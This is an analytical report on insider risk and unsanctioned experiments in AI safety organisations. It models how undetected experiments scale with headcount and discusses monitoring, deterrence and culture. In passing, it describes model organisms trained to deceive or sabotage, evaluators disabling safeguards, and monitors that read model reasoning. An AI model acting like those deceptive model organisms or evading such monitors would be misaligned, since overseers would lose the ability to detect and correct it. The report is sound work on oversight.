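# Insider risk and unsanctioned experiments in AI safety organisations: hiring when staff cannot be fully monitored

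## What an unsanctioned experiment is, and why no organisation sees all its staff's work

Insider risk is the chance that a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, information or premises causes harm through that access, by intent, misjudgement or carelessness. This report covers insider risk in AI safety organisations, meaning the nonprofits, government institutes and teams inside AI companies that study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. These organisations give their staff powerful models, large amounts of computing power and findings that could help someone do harm, and staff can use all of these in ways nobody agreed to. An unsanctioned experiment is a training run, model modification or test that a member of staff carries out without the approval the organisation's rules require.

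In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a safety nonprofit has written approval to study deception in a small language model. She fine-tunes it (trains it further on examples of her choosing) until it hides a fact from its users, then tests a detection method, which successfully detects the deception. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a strong one. The nonprofit has access to a much stronger model, which a developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) supplied for another project. Fresh approval takes three weeks and her paper is due in ten days, so she repeats the work on the stronger model over a weekend without asking. The detection method fails, which is useful for the field to know, but a capable model trained to deceive is now in a storage folder that only she knows about.

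Nothing has gone wrong yet, but she has added to capability risk, the danger that work will make AI systems more powerful or more hazardous, or spread the means to make them so. The people whose job was to weigh that danger against the value of the result had no opportunity to do it.

Because the definition depends on the organisation's own rules, a low count of unsanctioned experiments is weak evidence of safety on its own. An organisation with no approval process has no unsanctioned experiments, however reckless its research. Tightening the rules raises the count even if staff do nothing differently.

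### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists disagree about what an insider is, and about whether the term covers someone like the researcher above. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, reserve the term "human insider" for someone who "betrays trust" through potentially harmful behaviour. Their definition, which suits spies and fraudsters well, treats trust as the access an organisation gives people to things it values. The insider exploits that access, or intends to, in ways that could cause harm.

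The definition fits the researcher badly. She meets its literal terms, because she used her access in a way that could cause harm. But she thinks that the approval rule is too slow, that her employer exists to find out exactly this kind of thing, and that a sensible committee would have said yes, so "betrayal" is a strange word for what she did. Martin and Mercer's account of intention has the same problem. Their intentional insider knows that the act is illicit and potentially harmful, whereas the researcher knows she is breaking a rule but denies that the breach is dangerous. Martin and Mercer also give four marks of a trustworthy person: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency (doing what one said one would do). The researcher means well and is good at her job, but she lacks consistency. An employer who looks for talent and good intentions at interview would gladly hire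 her.

A definition that counts only people who betray trust as insiders is hard to use in hiring, because a manager has to think about people who have not done anything yet. NPSA, the British government's authority on personnel security, used to define an insider as someone who exploits their access. In May 2023 it dropped that requirement, and it now counts anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. It keeps a separate term, "insider threat", for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. Its reviewers had found that most definitions in the literature are based on access and do not mention malice. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of that literature, includes one such definition that extends to contractors and business partners, and another that allows for degrees, so that someone can be an insider with respect to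 a particular resource.

Access is the better test of who is an insider when making a hiring decision. By that test, an insider is anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and visiting assessors. The researcher was an insider with respect to both models, though her approval covered only one.

### Four kinds of conduct and three motives

If she had spent the weekend corrupting the training data so that the nonprofit's detector would fail later on, that would have been sabotage, which is deliberate damage to the organisation's systems or research. Copying the strong model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for a rival firm or a foreign state would have been theft or spying. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) singles out the loss of weights because it takes a model entirely out of the developer's control,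 and the new holder can then train away the safety measures. Telling a journalist what the strong model could do would have been unapproved disclosure. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) follows US government usage in separating leaks, where someone deliberately passes classified material to the media, from accidental "spills".

An unsanctioned experiment differs from all of these because the employee makes something new, using work tools for what looks like a work purpose, and need not steal, damage or disclose anything. General guidance has no category for it. *Secure your team*, from New Zealand's security intelligence service (NZSIS), sorts insider acts into disclosure or theft of information, corruption of processes, help with unauthorised access, sabotage, and violence. NZSIS does not claim that the list is exhaustive, and most employers have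 no reason to want a category for unapproved research. Delaney and colleagues, who write specifically for AI developers, concentrate on staff who catastrophically misuse, steal or maliciously modify internal models. But they also recommend that developers report violations of security protocols even when malicious intent has not been established, which could include an unsanctioned experiment if the approval rule counted as a security protocol. An unsanctioned experiment can also expose a model to theft, because an organisation does not guard a model it does not know about.

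The same unsanctioned experiment can come from malice, carelessness or conviction. Malicious staff want to do harm, or will accept it for money or revenge. Careless staff never checked whether the approval extended to a second model. Staff who act from conviction know the rule, have thought about it, and believe that breaking it is right.

Official classifications of insider threats have no clear place for people who break rules out of conviction. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes intentional threats as acts "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". Its unintentional threats are accidents and negligence, which includes knowing the policy and choosing to ignore it. Negligence is the nearest fit for the researcher, but she was not careless and may have set up her weekend run with great care. NZSIS also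 describes negligent insiders who knowingly break rules without meaning harm, but oddly classes them as "unwitting". The broader category of insider risk does include her, because the common definitions, as Pistillo and colleagues stress, require no malice and apply even where the insider believes the act to be righteous or harmless.

Research on ordinary office security suggests that deliberate but well-meant rule-breaking is common enough to plan for. *Getting Users Smart Quick about Security* (2022) attributes a major part of non-compliance to conflict between security rules and productive work, which a researcher with a ten-day deadline and a three-week queue would face. However, people's accounts of why they broke a rule are not always reliable. According to *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations* (2019), people who knowingly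 break policy tend to present the breach as tolerable or even admirable, partly to reduce their own guilt. The researcher may not know how much of her conviction was about safety and how much was about the paper she had due. Neither work studied AI laboratories, so they are evidence that the motive exists but little evidence of how common it is in this field.

### Why safety organisations hold hazardous material

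A safety organisation may own a deceptive model because testers cannot measure a danger that a model's safeguards hide.

Commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests and often come with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. A refusal doesn't show testers what the model could do for someone who got past it, so they switch safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations, the institute disabled the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying capability and gave the agents live internet access. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the institute also turned off some safeguards on Anthropic's models.

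Developers also keep "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues cite one that Anthropic made from its Claude Mythos Preview model and used in a virology trial. The trial compared people who had its help with people who had help from another model or none. Researchers also make some models worse on purpose. These are called model organisms, after the flies and mice used in biology. Anthropic trains some to sabotage openly and others to deceive, and checks whether its monitoring catches them. The hypothetical researcher's small model and the one in the hidden folder were both model organisms.

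Some people outside the developers also have hazardous access. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) thank OpenAI for letting them fine-tune its models without safety filters, through a programme for outside researchers. Developers' own staff may also work with models that the public does not yet have. Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Most of the public record on such access concerns developers and government testers, and it is harder to establish what access smaller nonprofits have.

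An organisation could prevent the researcher's unsanctioned weekend experiment by having no strong or deceptive models, but then it could not run the approved version either.

### What full monitoring would take

An alternative is to give staff the material and monitor how they use it. Full monitoring means recording and reviewing all staff work, so that someone would notice any unsanctioned experiment.

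Full monitoring would begin with complete logs of every exchange with a model, every fine-tuning job and every copy of the weights. It would also need compute accounting, which matches every use of computing power to a named person and an approved project. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models, and roughly how many people can query the models, fine-tune them or reach the weights, including those of retired models. They acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice. They also observe that internal models change fast, with short-lived variants and experimental alterations, so the set of things to log keeps changing.

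Someone then has to read the logs and understand them. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which a US government task force wrote for federal agencies, treats network monitoring, analysis of the results and programme personnel as separate parts of a programme. In research, the analysis is harder than the monitoring. The researcher's weekend work would appear in the logs as a fine-tuning job on data full of falsehoods, and so would her approved work. Only the name of the model would differ, and it would take someone who knows the project to judge whether her approval covers that model.

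Every organisation has a review capacity, the number of experiments it can examine properly in a year, and for most it will fall well short of the number their staff run, because informed review takes so much time. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty researchers each start five runs a week for 46 weeks of the year, making 4,600 runs. At an hour of review per run, checking them all would take 4,600 hours, or nearly three people's working year at 1,600 hours each. Those reviewers would have to be people who could otherwise be doing the research.

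Logs also cover only the organisation's own equipment. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, and Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) lists home internet connections and additional digital storage among the remote-work risks the agency now names. Infosecurity Magazine also highlights the effect of remote work on an organisation's control over physical and digital access. The gap is larger for AI research than for most office work, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and rent processors by the hour on a personal card. A researcher who learned a method at work can rerun it at home, and even accurate and complete logs of her employer's systems will not record it.

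To close that gap, an employer would have to inspect private devices and accounts, which privacy and employment law restrict. Delaney and colleagues add a caveat about those laws even when requesting aggregate figures on how many staff a company has flagged, which is far less intrusive than reading someone's laptop. CISA recommends including legal and privacy staff in the group that runs an insider threat programme.

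Even with more money and a more permissive law, research would be hard to monitor because it is novel. Software that looks for anomalies needs a normal pattern to compare against, and research routinely departs from the pattern. A committee approves a project before anyone knows the results, and a good researcher changes the plan as results come in. Somewhere between adjusting a setting and swapping in a different model, the researcher moves from approved to unapproved work, and two honest reviewers might disagree about where.

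OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had put "universal monitoring" on all agentic applications of its Astra model (those in which the model takes actions on its own), including training and evaluation, with automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response. Its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described this as monitoring of full trajectories, alongside stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints. Most safety organisations could not build this much, but it shows that a rich company can record one model's runs almost completely. However, the monitoring is meant to detect risky or misaligned behaviour by the model, not to check whether a person had permission to start the run. An approved deception experiment would presumably set off the same alarms as an unapproved one. Other capable organisations have had less monitoring. According to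 SecurityBrief UK, UK AISI was adding real-time monitoring to its cyber evaluations only after agents had strayed outside the bounds of a test.

Tighter monitoring can also lead staff to evade it. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) links heavy compliance burdens and lost productivity to "shadow security", the workarounds staff devise, and a researcher who finds the official cluster too closely watched can turn to a rented one. Martin and Mercer say that access controls are never watertight and that no single process or technology gives complete security. They also say that organisations underestimate covert insiders because they mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. The detection rate, the share of unsanctioned experiments that an organisation finds, is therefore below 100% everywhere, and an organisation cannot calculate it from its own records because they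 omit the experiments it missed.

### The hiring decision

An employer that cannot fully monitor its staff has to decide in advance how much to entrust to whom. Each new hire adds safety research, but also adds unseen work that the organisation must take on trust. Screening applicants is not enough, because most known insiders, as Martin and Mercer note, turn to harmful conduct after they have joined. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes from an incident at ByteDance that even junior insiders could substantially threaten AI models, so worrying only about senior staff does little to help. Staff also tend to accumulate access as they change roles and keep their old permissions.

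So a safety organisation that wants to grow must decide whom to hire, how fast, and under what access controls, meaning the rules and technical limits on who may use which models, data and computing power, and with whose approval. One school of thought would keep the organisation small, another would let it grow behind screening and strict access controls, and a third would rely mainly on trust, open dissent and outside assessors. The choice depends on how often staff act without authorisation, how reliably organisations find out, and whether the additional research is worth the additional risk. Most of the public evidence on these questions comes from AI companies, which have far more money and infrastructure than the nonprofit in the example.

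## How undetected experiments increase with headcount

When an organisation grows to five times its size, the number of unsanctioned experiments it fails to notice can grow much more than fivefold, because the number of experiments grows with the staff while the number of people qualified to check them may not. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large the increase can be. Real cases that bear on those numbers come later.

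### From one person's risk to the organisation's

Suppose an organisation has N members of staff, and each has a probability p of running one unsanctioned experiment in a given year. A particular person then has a probability of 1 − p of running none. If people act independently, the probability that nobody runs one is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each staff member independently has a 1% chance of running an unsanctioned experiment in a given year. The chance of at least one such experiment that year is 18% with 20 staff and 63% with 100.

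This probability cannot exceed 100%, so it doesn't show whether to expect one unsanctioned experiment or five. The expected number, Np, has no upper limit. With 20 staff it is 0.2 a year, or one every five years, and with 100 staff it is 1 a year.

Now suppose that each person carries out k experiments a year and that the organisation can review R of the total, picked at random. When reviewers examine an unsanctioned experiment, they recognise it as unsanctioned with probability q. This example uses k = 20, R = 400 and q = 0.8. An "experiment" here is a batch of perhaps a dozen runs under a single approval, so k is far below the number of runs a researcher starts. Two full-time reviewers can review 400 experiments a year if each experiment takes one reviewer a working day.

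The share of experiments that the organisation reviews, a, is R/(kN), or 1 if there is capacity to spare. The detection rate is therefore qa, and the expected number of undetected unsanctioned experiments in a year is:

Np(1 − qa)

| Staff | Chance of at least one | Share reviewed | Detection rate | Expected undetected per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |
| 40 | 33% | 50% | 40% | 0.24 |
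| 60 | 45% | 33% | 27% | 0.44 |
| 80 | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 16% | 0.84 |

Going from 20 to 100 staff raises the number of undetected experiments from 0.04 to 0.84, a 21-fold increase for five times the staff. Unsanctioned experiments become five times as common, and the share that goes undetected rises 4.2 times, from 20% to 84%. Doubling the staff from 20 to 40 already multiplies undetected experiments by six. AI agents that run experiments on a researcher's behalf would raise k, so fewer people would exhaust the same capacity.

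### The hiring rule

While the organisation has review capacity to spare, a is 1 and the expected number of undetected experiments is Np(1 − q). One more member of staff adds p(1 − q), or 0.002 a year. Once capacity is full, a is R/(kN), and the formula becomes:

Np − pqR/k

The second term does not contain N, so one more employee now adds all of p, or 0.01 a year. Reviewers will still look at some of the new person's experiments, but they will have to skip other people's to do so.

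Let H be the average harm of one undetected experiment, and V the value of a year of the new person's safety work, in the same units. While there is spare capacity, the hire is worth making if V exceeds p(1 − q)H. Once capacity is full, V must exceed pH. If V is one researcher-year, then with the illustrative numbers the hire is worth making if H is below 500 researcher-years while there is spare capacity, but only if H is below 100 once capacity is full. Whether the real harm is close to either figure is discussed later.

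The rule leaves out salaries and treats a detected experiment as harmless. That is reasonable for a deceptive model in a hidden folder, which the organisation can delete, but wrong for an experiment that has already leaked the model's weights by the time a reviewer opens the file. For harm of that kind, each hire adds an expected harm of pH, starting with the first, even when reviewers have spare capacity.

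The organisation could hire a reviewer instead. A reviewer who does 200 reviews a year can check every experiment by ten researchers and recognises eight in ten of the unsanctioned ones, which reduces the expected number of undetected experiments by 8p. Once the existing reviewers are at capacity, one more reviewer offsets eight unreviewed researchers. An organisation with 108 researchers and three reviewers has the same expected number of undetected experiments, 0.84, as one with 100 researchers and two reviewers.

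Another researcher brings a net benefit of V − pH and a reviewer brings 8pH, so the reviewer is the better hire when H exceeds about 11 researcher-years. When H is between 11 and 100, an organisation at full capacity would gain from another researcher but would gain more from a reviewer. If it counts only its research output, it would probably hire the researcher.

Reviewers also have access, so they are insiders too. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear plants can increase the risk they are there to reduce. If a reviewer were as likely as a researcher to run an unsanctioned experiment, the offset would fall from eight researchers to seven. More review also does not reduce a large organisation's risk to that of a small one. Even if ten reviewers examined everything that 100 researchers do, the expected number of undetected experiments would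 still be 0.2 a year, five times the figure for 20 researchers.

### Why good intentions do not keep p low

Good motives are not enough to keep p very low, even though people who join a safety organisation usually care about preventing harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. It considers situations in which each of several people could take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do good. In one hypothetical example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others' caution has no effect.

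In their mathematical version, each person estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so the step is a bad idea. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one person does is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives about 50% with four people and 97% with 20. Few people would misjudge a much worse idea, with a true value of −3, but the chance that someone tries it still rises from about 3% with 20 people to 13% with 100.

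The model assumes that nobody is selfish and that estimates are right on average. The average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the most optimistic person decides what happens, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group. The researcher who ran her deception experiment over a weekend may have had nineteen colleagues who considered something similar and decided against it, but their restraint would not have protected the organisation from her.

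Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the curse. People can pool what they know before anyone acts, though they may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share. They can also discount their own judgement by asking what the step is likely to be worth given that everyone else who could have taken it has declined. In one worked example, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only if it exceeds 1. Few people could do such a calculation for a real experiment. The most practical remedy, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to leave the decision to a group or an institution while continuing to think for oneself.

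An approval rule works provided that it does not introduce the opposite bias. If any one member of a committee can block an experiment, the most pessimistic member decides, and the committee will reject too much useful research. A majority vote avoids both errors, and it came close to the best possible result in a simulated comparison.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and conformity already hold people back, so a further principle of deference would mostly obstruct progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with his clearance would presumably have voted against leaking them. His example is a good reason to protect staff who disclose wrongdoing, but a weaker defence of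 running a hazardous experiment in secret, since the researcher could have argued her case to the committee and waited three weeks.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but points out that existing institutions often limit the problem. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later stages of testing should catch the side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. Unlike the drug, a model kept in a hidden folder gets no later testing.

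### Deterrence by random review

So far p has been fixed, but people may behave differently if they expect a check. Deterrence requires the expected penalty to exceed the gain, so qa × S must be greater than G, where G is what someone gains from an unsanctioned experiment and S is the penalty if they are caught. In the 20-person organisation, where the detection rate is 80%, the penalty must exceed 1.25 times the gain. With 100 staff and the same two reviewers, the rate is 16% and the penalty must exceed 6.25 times the gain. An organisation that outgrows its reviewers therefore loses some deterrence as well as some detection, and p may rise as a falls.

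Evidence from other fields suggests that random checks can change behaviour. In a randomised experiment on local governments in Brazil, raising the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption by about 15 points, but had no detectable effect on the quality of local health services (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018, *Audit risk and rent extraction*). However, corrupt officials are much easier to deter than most researchers because they are after money and stand to lose it.

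*Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) covers a setting closer to a safety organisation, but uses a simulation instead of real laboratories. It models 100 labs that compete to publish, so that careless labs multiply and false findings spread. Research quality avoided collapse in only 0.2% of simulations without audits, but in 95% when 1.94% of papers were audited. Most of the benefit came from labs that took more care after an audit of their own work or of a related lab's, and much less came from the removal of bad labs. But this response was an assumption of the model, and one audit in three closed a lab. The result shows that a small amount of random review can be enough if people respond strongly to it, but the simulation did not test whether they would.

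Staff who act from conviction are likely to respond weakly to penalties. A researcher who believes her experiment could help prevent a catastrophe counts that benefit as part of G, and no penalty an employer can impose is large enough to outweigh it. She may even be willing to be dismissed for it. Penalties can still outweigh her other motive, which is to finish a paper due in ten days.

The organisation can also reduce G directly. G is what she gains by running the experiment now rather than waiting for approval, so a committee that answered in two days instead of three weeks would remove most of the temptation. Explaining the unilateralist's curse might help with the rest, because it gives someone with strong convictions a reason to doubt her own estimate without doubting her motives.

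### Testing the assumptions

The formula for the probability of at least one unsanctioned experiment assumes that staff act independently. *Safety Cases* (2024), which considers how developers could argue that their AI systems are safe, rejects the same formula as naive when applied to AI subsystems. One reason is that developers who notice a failed attempt will react, perhaps by withdrawing every similar system, which changes the odds of later attempts. Similarly, an organisation that catches one unsanctioned experiment will probably tighten its controls, so assuming independence may overstate how many follow.

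Staff also share deadlines, managers and opinions, so their breaches cluster. Suppose nobody is tempted in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a clash between a conference deadline and a slow committee raises everyone's p to 10%. The average is still 1%. With 100 staff, the chance of at least one unsanctioned experiment in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to 10%, but about ten are expected in the bad year. The expected number over the decade does not change, so the hiring rule still holds, but nine years without an experiment are very little evidence that the tenth will be the same.

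Secrets are harder to keep when more people share them. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models how long a conspiracy lasts before someone exposes it, using known scandals to estimate the chance of exposure. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, reuses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of participants and p is now the small chance that any one of them reveals the secret. An unsanctioned experiment by a team of six is therefore more likely to come to light than one by a lone researcher, even if no reviewer looks at it, so the experiments that stay hidden are disproportionately the work of people acting alone.

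The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant while an organisation hires. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that pressure to recruit guards quickly can lead to thinner background checks, lower standards and less training. He cites interviews suggesting that this happened at some American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. An interview published by Stanford News (2017) makes a similar argument that vetting for security clearances often becomes less reliable as more people need them. According to a 2014 government report, 5.1 million Americans held clearances. If the 80 people who take the model organisation from 20 staff to 100 each have a p of 2% instead of 1%, the expected number of undetected experiments rises from 0.84 to 1.51.

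A larger staff can also lower p. Bunn observes that a larger guard force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. If two people each had an independent 1% chance of going along with an unsanctioned experiment, there would be a one in 10,000 chance that both did. Two researchers who share an office and believe the same theory are not independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

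Bunn's main criticism of Sagan, that his result depended on an assumed curve, applies to any model of this type, including this one. To illustrate how guards shirk when they can rely on others, Sagan subtracted 15 percentage points from each guard's effectiveness for every guard added, which made a force of six useless. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added, and the force never became useless. With a multiplier of 0.95, it soon reached nearly 100% effectiveness. There were no public data to show which curve was right. The linear increase in undetected experiments once review capacity is full is also an assumption, and the increase would not be linear in an organisation whose p changes with its size.

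A q of 0.8 may be too high, because people are poor at spotting things they almost never see. With 100 staff and a p of 1%, only one experiment in 2,000 is unsanctioned, so a reviewer who checks 200 a year would come across one about every ten years. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity checks, found that participants made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when the rare kind made up 20% of the total. It predicts worse performance in real screening, where fakes are much scarcer. Bunn describes how nuclear plants measure their defences with mock attacks. A safety organisation could measure q in a similar way, by planting dummy unsanctioned experiments among the real experiments under review.

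Even an alert reviewer will miss work that leaves no record. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* raises the same difficulty about ordinary laboratories. If half of all unsanctioned experiments take place on rented or private machines, the chance of recognising one is effectively 0.4, and even the 20-person organisation would miss 0.12 experiments a year, three times the original figure.

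Random review also makes poor use of scarce reviewers, because some experiments are far more dangerous than others. Suppose that a fifth of the experiments in the 100-person organisation involve hazardous models, and that unsanctioned experiments are as common among them as elsewhere. If the two reviewers examine only the hazardous experiments, they have just enough time to cover all 400. Undetected hazardous experiments then fall from about 0.17 a year under random review to 0.04, the same as the rate of undetected experiments of all kinds in the 20-person organisation. Under these assumptions, targeting offsets most of the danger added by growth without requiring more reviewers.

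*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) showed that screening people in proportion to how suspicious they seem finds a rare offender no faster than screening at random, because screeners keep stopping the same innocent people. If screeners cannot remember whom they have checked, the best policy is to check people in proportion to the square root of their probability of being the offender, so that someone nine times as likely to be the offender is checked three times as often. An organisation with a list of its experiments can do better by checking each one once, starting with the most hazardous. But Press also found that this advantage shrinks when a check can miss the offender, because reviewers then have to repeat checks.

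Staff can also adapt to targeting. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) studied government purchasing in Chile, where audits were meant to encourage competitive auctions. Auctions left a longer paper trail, and auditors made more than twice as many checks on them as on comparable direct contracts, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Audited officials responded by using fewer auctions and more direct contracts. A safety organisation that examines only experiments labelled hazardous gives its staff a reason to avoid the label, so it should reserve some capacity for random checks on the rest.

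The hiring rule uses an average for H, which can mislead when a few cases do nearly all the harm. Suppose that 99 undetected experiments in 100 each do one unit of harm and the hundredth does 10,000. The average is about 101. With 0.84 undetected experiments a year, an organisation would wait about 120 years on average for a severe one. Until then, it would estimate H at 1 from its own experience and set its hiring threshold about a hundred times too low. Fifty such organisations together would expect a severe case about every two and a half years, so if they share their records, they can estimate H better than any one of them could alone. Armstrong adds that people have so little data on rare disasters that they have to estimate them from theory, which makes their estimates differ more and worsens the unilateralist's curse.

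### The three positions as beliefs about p, q, R and H

All three views on growth are compatible with this arithmetic, but they assume different values for its terms. Those who would stay small think H is large, good reviewers are too scarce for R to keep up with hiring, and p rises when an organisation recruits in a hurry. Those who would grow with screening and access controls think screening lowers p, controls keep most staff away from the experiments with the highest H, and organisations can buy more R. Those who rely on trust, open dissent and outside assessors think p is low among people who feel trusted and rises when they feel watched. They also expect colleagues to notice much of what reviewers miss, which raises the detection rate without using R.

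Favourable numbers can make each policy look safe. An organisation that stays at 20 people has 0.04 undetected experiments a year. If screening halves p and ten reviewers examine everything, an organisation of 100 has 0.10 a year, a lower rate per researcher. If trust halves p and colleagues report half of what two reviewers miss, an organisation of 100 has 0.21 a year, about the same rate per researcher as the organisation of 20.

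The case for staying small requires a fairly specific combination of beliefs. With the illustrative p and q, an organisation should stop at 20 people only if H is between 100 and 500 researcher-years. If H is below 100, it should keep hiring even when its reviewers are fully occupied. If H is above 500, the first 20 people were not worth hiring either, unless their work was more valuable than that of later recruits. Even within the range, an organisation that could find another reviewer for every ten researchers should grow, so the argument for staying small depends heavily on the claim that it cannot.

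## The case for staying small

People who would keep a safety organisation small tend to think that trust is harder to find than reviewers. In a group of ten, everyone knows roughly what the others are working on and how seriously they take its dangers, so someone is likely to object to a rash idea before it becomes an experiment. A group that doubles every year always has many people who do not yet know each other this well, and hiring more reviewers does not change that.

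### Culture before headcount

Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, makes this case in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023). Under the plan in his title, researchers use a weak AI system to help align a stronger one, which means getting it to do what its makers intend. They repeat this with increasingly strong systems, keep each one under tight constraints, and stop if the next would be too dangerous. Most of the debate is about whether these techniques would work, but Arnold assumes they would and asks whether a company's staff would keep using them.

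Arnold expects trouble, especially in larger companies, because caution is slow and annoying. Employees who doubt the danger will probably get round the safety procedures or comply only on paper, and they are hard to screen out or persuade. Engineers also have some reason to suspect new procedures, because they have met plenty that were pointless. He therefore wants staff to believe in the spirit of the rules as well as follow the letter. That would help with doubters, but the researcher in the weekend example took the dangers of AI very seriously, and she broke her employer's rules partly because she believed in the spirit of its mission. To stop her, the culture would also have needed to include respect for the approval process itself.

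A large staff is also harder to manage during a pause. If a company's leaders decide that its next model is too dangerous to build, dozens of people may suddenly have nothing to do. Managers can tell them to stop work, which is demoralising, or let them choose their own projects, in which case they may go on making AI more capable without supervision. Managers can also invent tasks for them, but doing so takes up time the managers need to think about the dangerous model. Safety nonprofits rarely build frontier models, but one that suspended its research on deceptive models after an accident would also have idle researchers with the skills, and perhaps the access, to continue it.

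Staff who disagree with a pause can also resign and take what they know to a less careful employer. Revoking their access does not remove that knowledge, so each person who learns a hazardous method adds to this risk for the rest of their career.

Arnold's main advice to founders is to stay small until they are sure that the company's culture is good and know how they will preserve it among many more people. The advice limits the speed of growth more than the eventual size. Suppose each member can bring one newcomer into the culture every two years, and newcomers soon do the same. An organisation of 20 could grow by half each year and reach 100 in four years.

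The advice rests mainly on judgement. Arnold also claims that a developer will end up causing a catastrophe unless it makes organisational adequacy one of its top three priorities. He bases this on a decade of trying to change cultures, and admits that he may not persuade people with different experience. He says that many valuable startups stayed small for a very long time, but names none. He is writing for companies that hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, whereas a research nonprofit has less to pause and usually less to steal.

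### Evidence from high-reliability organisations

Arnold draws outside evidence from research on high-reliability organisations, which do complex and dangerous work but have very few serious failures. His examples are nuclear power plants, airports and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Writers on the subject usually credit staff who treat near misses as warnings, distrust simple explanations, pay attention to what is happening instead of what the plan predicted, and prepare to recover from surprises. They also credit the practice of letting the person who knows most about a problem make the decision in a crisis, whatever their rank.

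Arnold found few other good examples. He thinks this is partly because researchers have neglected the topic, but mostly because the world is bad at reliability. Some American healthcare organisations set out in 2007 to learn from the aircraft carriers, and twelve years later they claimed to have greatly reduced their error rates. One of them, Genesis Health System, serves five hospitals in Iowa. Its report shows a falling "serious safety event rate" over about eight years of changes to management and culture.

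Arnold says he does not know what the rate measures, because the report is vague, and he is not sure he believes the hospitals' claims. Genesis was also reporting its own results, and a fall in one hospital group cannot show that the new culture caused it. But his argument depends only on how long the change took. Hospitals get clear feedback, and their staff all want to avoid killing patients. If a comparable change took them eight years, an AI company whose mistakes are harder to see should not expect to manage it faster. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the developer DeepMind, had given even odds of AGI by 2030, and a company that started an eight-year programme when Arnold wrote would finish in 2031.

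This is a better argument for starting early than for staying small. An aircraft carrier has a crew of thousands, and Arnold describes the crews as 18-year-olds with six months of training. If so, a very reliable organisation can be large and can constantly take in inexperienced recruits. Arnold would probably answer that carriers already have the culture, and that a small organisation can acquire it more easily because fewer people will resist the change. Carrier crews also repeat the same operations every day and see at once when a landing goes wrong. A safety organisation seldom repeats experiments like this, and an unsanctioned experiment may show no sign that anything is wrong.

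Arnold thinks that biological laboratories may be a closer comparison. A former laboratory worker told him that the field was heavily regulated, but that staff did as little for safety as they could get away with and managers argued for the lowest safety category they could. This is one person's impression, but it resembles how the Chilean officials moved away from the type of purchase that auditors checked most. The account suggests that rules achieve little in a group of any size whose members do not believe in them.

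### A standard that everyone has to meet

Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a stricter standard in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote it in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded, released it in 2022. Three of the dimensions are who controls the project, whether it is committed to the common good, and whether it has enough resources. The other three concern staff more directly. Closure is the ability to keep research private by default. Operational security protects code and other secrets from theft. Alignment mindset is a deep understanding of how hard and dangerous it is to align an AGI. For each dimension, Yudkowsky describes token, improving and adequate efforts.

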